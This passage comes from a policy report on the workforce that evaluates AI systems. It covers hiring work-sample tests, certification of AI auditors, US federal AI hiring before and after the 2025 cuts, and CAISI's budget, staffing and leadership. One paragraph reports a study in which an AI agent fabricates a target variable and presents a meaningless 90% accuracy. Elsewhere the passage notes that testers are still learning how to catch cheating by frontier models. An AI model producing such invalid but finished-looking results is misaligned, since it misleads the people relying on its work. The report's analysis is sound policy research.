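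The planted flaws need checking too. In *FLAWS* (2025), people judged 53 of 59 errors inserted by one AI model to be valid, and 57 of 59 from another. At the lower rate, about two of the employer's 20 flaws wouldn't be real flaws. Setting the right difficulty is also hard. The first errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that AI models caught them easily, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For a study of human reviewers, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) removed errors that were almost impossible to find in the time available, such as tiny changes to numbers, leaving 36 errors.

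An employer also has to decide whether candidates may use AI. It seems best to have them do one report without it, to see their own judgement, and another with it, because that is how they will work. Even then, the test covers only the reviewing part of the job, and won't show whether someone would stop a deployment under strong pressure from a sales director.

### Do any of these predict better evaluations?

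A short search of preprints in December 2026 found no study of whether any certificate or hiring test predicts how well someone will evaluate AI systems. In the closest match, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, had 30 minutes and an AI agent to do a task that a large US software company had used to hire data scientists.

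The task was to predict which employees would leave, using data that didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would make up that record from some of the variables and then predict it from the same variables, so its accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 trained models that participants submitted, 11 had this flaw. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce something invalid. Experts more often broke the problem down and checked the agent's work closely.

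The study supports using work samples, because the invalid notebooks looked finished and an employer who judged them by appearance would have hired the wrong people. But Ma and colleagues measured expertise with a survey and did not compare people with and without certificates. They also call their findings hypothesis-generating, which seems right for a study of 20 people.

### Certify now or wait?

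The UK has gone further than the US towards establishing an AI assurance profession. Its government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government preferred to start with individuals, but warned that setting up a regulated profession immediately "may be premature". In June 2026 it launched a consortium led by the computing institute BCS. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium has an initial year to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, among other things. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as the likely starting point for certification.

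The main reason to certify people now is that buyers can't judge quality for themselves. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly argues that readers of published evaluations can't tell whether auditors had the skills for the job unless the auditors report their qualifications.

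A certificate only solves this problem if the people who hold it do better work, and nobody seems to have shown that this is true of any certificate. The UK government found the quality of existing certificates hard to establish, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. A poor certificate could make things worse if buyers stopped asking questions once they saw it. Supporters can reply that certification also makes it possible to punish misconduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight body that could revoke auditors' credentials and fine them. A rule against auditing a client's system after advising on it would be worth enforcing even if the certification exam were mediocre.

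Evaluation methods are unsettled, which is one reason to wait. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how AI systems fit together and found that over 66% were concepts or proposals, and that most lacked an independent external auditor. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters, so an examiner can hardly mark a candidate down for omitting one.

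Supporters of early certification could answer that sampling, independence and clear reporting are settled enough to test in an exam. SFIA also treats AI governance and assurance as established skills applied in a new setting. This argument is convincing for the hospital's test but less so for frontier models, where testers are still learning how to catch cheating. Certificates would at least need to expire. ISTQB certificates from 2021 remain valid without a retake, although ISTQB released its dedicated material on generative AI only in 2026.

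Certificates can also exclude able people. An excellent statistician with no audit or accounting qualification can't sit the AAIA exam, and a doctor who has spent ten years testing diagnostic software might not have the IT experience that ISO requires. But entry rules cause this problem, and IAPP has none. An exam body could admit anyone and use a work-sample test to decide who passes, although marking it would cost far more than marking multiple-choice questions.

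On this evidence, voluntary certificates in the settled parts of the work are worth having now, as long as anyone can apply for them and they expire. Compulsory certificates are much harder to justify, because they would keep people out of the job based on exams that nobody has shown to predict good work.

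## How scarce are these people, and has government hired enough of them?

Rules that keep qualified people out do more harm if those people are already scarce. Whether they are depends on how a shortage is measured. An economist might look for posts that stay empty or pay that keeps rising, while an official might ask which tests nobody has had time to run. These measures can give different results. For example, an agency with no money to advertise jobs has no vacancies, so it looks fully staffed even if models go untested. All three measures also require somebody to decide which jobs to include.

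### Counting the workforce

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce. The department should be the easiest place to count AI testers and risk specialists, since it has already written roles for them. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that it had not coded the roles in its personnel systems, set a timeline for doing so or made anyone responsible for it. As a result, the department couldn't properly assess the AI staff it had or forecast how many it would need.

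GAO made three recommendations. As of its last update, in September 2025, the department had partly addressed the one on making its workforce plans consistent, but the two on assigning responsibility and setting a timeline were still open. In August 2024 the department had promised to code the roles by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by the end of March 2027, but it said it needed more money. It was also planning to hire more than 9,000 people for AI and related roles by fiscal 2025, though without a reliable count it would be hard to tell whether it had succeeded.

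Estimates for the rest of the field are rough. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), which draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, reports that frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ "hundreds of researchers" on alignment, safety and security. That gives an order of magnitude, but it includes people who make models safer as well as people who test them. Evaluation and red-teaming is only one of the eight kinds of expertise the institute distinguishes, so the number of evaluators must be smaller, though this figure doesn't show by how much.

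Job advertisements are easier to count. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which a little over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI capabilities. AI listings rose from zero in 2016 to 318 in 2024. These figures measure demand only loosely, because one listing can lead to several hires or none.

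Federal agencies must report how they test and monitor AI systems they use as the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that in 2025, more than 85% of the deployed systems in this category lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. This is probably the best sign of a shortage of skilled staff in the civilian agencies, but it isn't conclusive. Some agencies may have done the tests and not reported them, and others may have had capable staff whom nobody asked to do the work.

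### The talent surge

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 launched a "National AI Talent Surge" to bring AI specialists into government. The table shows the hires reported in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* and an OPM news release (2024).

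| By | Hires so far |
|---|---|
| End of March 2024 | More than 172 |
| July 2024 | More than 200 |
| November 2024 | More than 250 |

It isn't clear whether these 250 hires were half of the goal or a third. Federal News Network reported a target of 500 hires by the end of fiscal 2025. But the task force described the 500 as additional to the hires agencies had already made or planned for the summer of 2024, which makes the total about 750. Neither total includes the Defense Department. Agencies also told the task force that it would take over 350 more people to meet their current needs.

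The surge covered "AI and AI-enabling roles", which included lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters as well as the data scientists who would build and test models. None of these totals separates the testers from everyone else. If 20 of the 250 could have designed the hospital's test of 149 emergencies, they would have been a useful start for a few agencies, but not nearly enough if the government needed 200.

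The surge did attract applicants. In the month after the order, the technology fellowship programmes taking part received 288% more AI applications on average than in earlier periods. Agencies could also hire fairly quickly because OPM let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for several kinds of AI job. About 30% of the advertisements for AI and related roles used this shortcut.

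### The cuts of 2025

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and large cuts to the federal workforce began soon afterwards. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* explains that many of the new AI staff were still on probation that February, which made them easier to dismiss. (DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk.) In Bennett's April 2025 TIME article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, former officials said that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the surge's hires. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that 10% remained.

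That would be about 25 people, by one former official's estimate. A year later, Brookings considered it unclear how much of this talent the government had lost. Losses across the whole federal workforce are better documented. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts nearly 378,000 departures in 2025 and about 127,000 hires.

Layoffs caused few of the departures among technology staff. Defense One (2026) reports that about 450 people were laid off, while many others retired, resigned or accepted deferred resignation offers that came with a warning that their jobs might not be safe. Quirarte resigned after 23 days. But the reason for a departure makes no difference to a testing team that has lost its only statistician.

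In April 2025 the Trump administration's budget office also told agencies to recruit people with experience in "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". Someone who builds and runs AI systems may or may not be good at testing them. In December the government launched the US Tech Force, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) describes as a plan to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for one or two years.

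Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Early-career staff could run tests that someone else had designed, but many would leave at about the time they were ready to design their own. Permanent jobs were scarcer. Brookings counted only 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. That is about half the 2024 total, even though it covers a longer period, but the two counts may not include the same kinds of job.

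The government also had fewer people to do the hiring. HR Dive reports a GAO finding that OPM lost 35% of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026.

### Six teams, none hiring

CAISI, the government's centre for testing frontier models, needs the skills in the 2023 notice more than almost any other federal office. On 19 December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to help CAISI with 17 tasks under the AI Action Plan. These included testing models' abilities in hacking and biology, checking whether benchmarks were statistically valid and writing a technical report on estimating uncertainty. CAISI wanted software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biology experts, and people experienced in measuring how AI systems behave in real settings. The list covers TEVV and domain expertise well but doesn't mention risk managers. People could join as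 employees or guest researchers, or work with CAISI through a non-profit.

Nine months later, none of the centre's six teams was recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name and is marked as updated on 30 September 2026, lists agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships, each with a note that the team "is not hiring at this time". The only opening it mentions is the applied systems team's research associateship, which has two application cycles a year. Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

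NIST doesn't explain the pause. The update came on the last day of the fiscal year, so the teams may have been waiting for a new budget. The centre also had no permanent director.

### What CAISI can afford

CAISI's budget is small by every available measure. The figures below come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks, and from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which covers the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), a bill to establish the centre in law.

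| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million | The amount H.R. 9363 would authorise for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress estimate for a minimal CAISI |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
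| $84 million | Institute for Progress estimate for all the AI Action Plan tasks on preparing for advanced AI |
| $100 million | An amendment to H.R. 9363, which its sponsor withdrew |

The Institute for Progress assumes that an employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 18% of the new total for contractors (10%) and computing (8%), which brings the cost to about $454,000 per person. At this rate, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $84 million for about 185. CAISI's actual headcount could differ from these estimates, because its costs may be different and guest researchers may be on someone else's payroll. Still, the estimates show why a centre with six teams might have to stop hiring.

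The UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Most of the difference between these ratios seems to come from the loan. The two reports imply similar budgets for AISI, at about $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million).

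Transformer's ratios imply that AISI has somewhat less than twice as much money per member of staff. The extra money could go to salaries, computing or research grants, so the ratios don't show that Britain pays its testers better.

The British institute's output is easier to see. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. AISI still makes mistakes despite its larger budget, as its July incident shows.

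### Three leaders since April

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce Department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head and still held both jobs as of an Associated Press report in November.

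By then CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from releasing its assessments of models in June. Members of Congress began asking why in August. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

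Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress test results that embarrass AI companies. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. They could be right about the money, but an evaluator's findings are worth less if outsiders can't see them and suspect someone has edited them. The halt in publication also makes recruitment harder, since many researchers want their work to be public.

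H.R. 9363 would give the centre a legal basis, making it harder for an administration to abolish. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient", but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Both this bill and the workforce bill, H.R. 9334, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

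### Why is it so hard to build a team?

Pay is the most common explanation. The America First Policy Institute compares the $195,200 salary limit for most federal staff, or $250,600 with bonuses, with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. New recruits may also have to sell shares in their old employers. Biden's task force, from the other side of politics, also acknowledged that government could not match private pay for technical roles. There are exceptions to the limits, and some excellent people accept lower pay, such as Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models and whom Transformer names as CAISI's head of AI safety. But a centre can't rely on finding many people willing to give up half their income or more.

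Others blame the hiring process. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the US can't get the clearances that much of this work would need because they aren't citizens. The institute was studying how to bring in experts during a crisis, when a three-month delay could be disastrous. A good candidate for a permanent job may tolerate the same delay.

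Pay limits, slow hiring and clearances can't easily explain why things got worse after 2024, because all three already existed during the surge. Job security and political support did change, and a researcher with another offer would have good reason to avoid a job where the director might last only four days. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the Biden White House's AI office, told Bennett that after the cuts many people would "think twice" about working in government. Mulligan served the previous administration and might be expected to criticise this one, but the America First Policy Institute also wants Congress to protect CAISI from political turnover.

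For CAISI in particular, a limited budget is a simpler explanation. Higher salary limits wouldn't help much if the budget covered only 33 people, and faster clearances wouldn't help a team that isn't hiring.

It is also possible that too few qualified people exist. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president, called the Defense Department's lack of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to the United States being ready for AI by 2025. The Institute for Law & AI found that most of the relevant experts work outside government. That is a different problem from a shortage, since those experts could in principle move into government. Tech Force has drawn interest from 35,000 people, but nobody knows how many of them could plan a sound evaluation. Finding out would be difficult, because no hiring test has been shown to predict who will do good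 evaluations and, according to the institute, hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge specialists.

Unstable support and a small budget seem to best explain CAISI's weakness in 2026. Pay and clearances probably matter more for the most experienced specialists, who have the best alternatives. A real shortage of people is most plausible in frontier testing, where the methods are so new that few people can have practised them for long.

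### Borrowing people and buying tests

Government can borrow some of the people it can't hire, but each route has limits. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend a researcher to an agency and share the cost. The act excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. Agencies can appoint people from those companies as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a reserve corps of experts who would have their clearances in advance and train together regularly. The corps would be useful in an emergency, but CAISI has new models to test all year. The Institute for Progress considers staff loans a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for its minimal version of CAISI.

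Letting companies lend staff would make more testers available, but a tester on loan from OpenAI shouldn't assess models from OpenAI or its competitors. There are only a few frontier developers, so that tester would have little left to assess.

Outside evaluators can do more of the technical work. The Institute for Progress thinks that much of the research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack can be done outside government, and that companies already test general capabilities well. Tests that depend on classified information are harder to contract out, because the contractor's staff need clearances too.

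An agency that buys an evaluation still needs someone who can judge it. The hospital could pay a firm to run its 149 cases, but its own staff would have to notice if the firm had used the wrong patients, and decide what to do about a miss. Federal agencies already depend heavily on vendors. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72% of the deployed federal AI systems that had records of who developed them.

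According to Transformer, the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to use licensed independent auditors, but not to follow the auditors' recommendations. CAISI would run the licensing, so it would need enough experienced evaluators of its own to recognise a bad audit.
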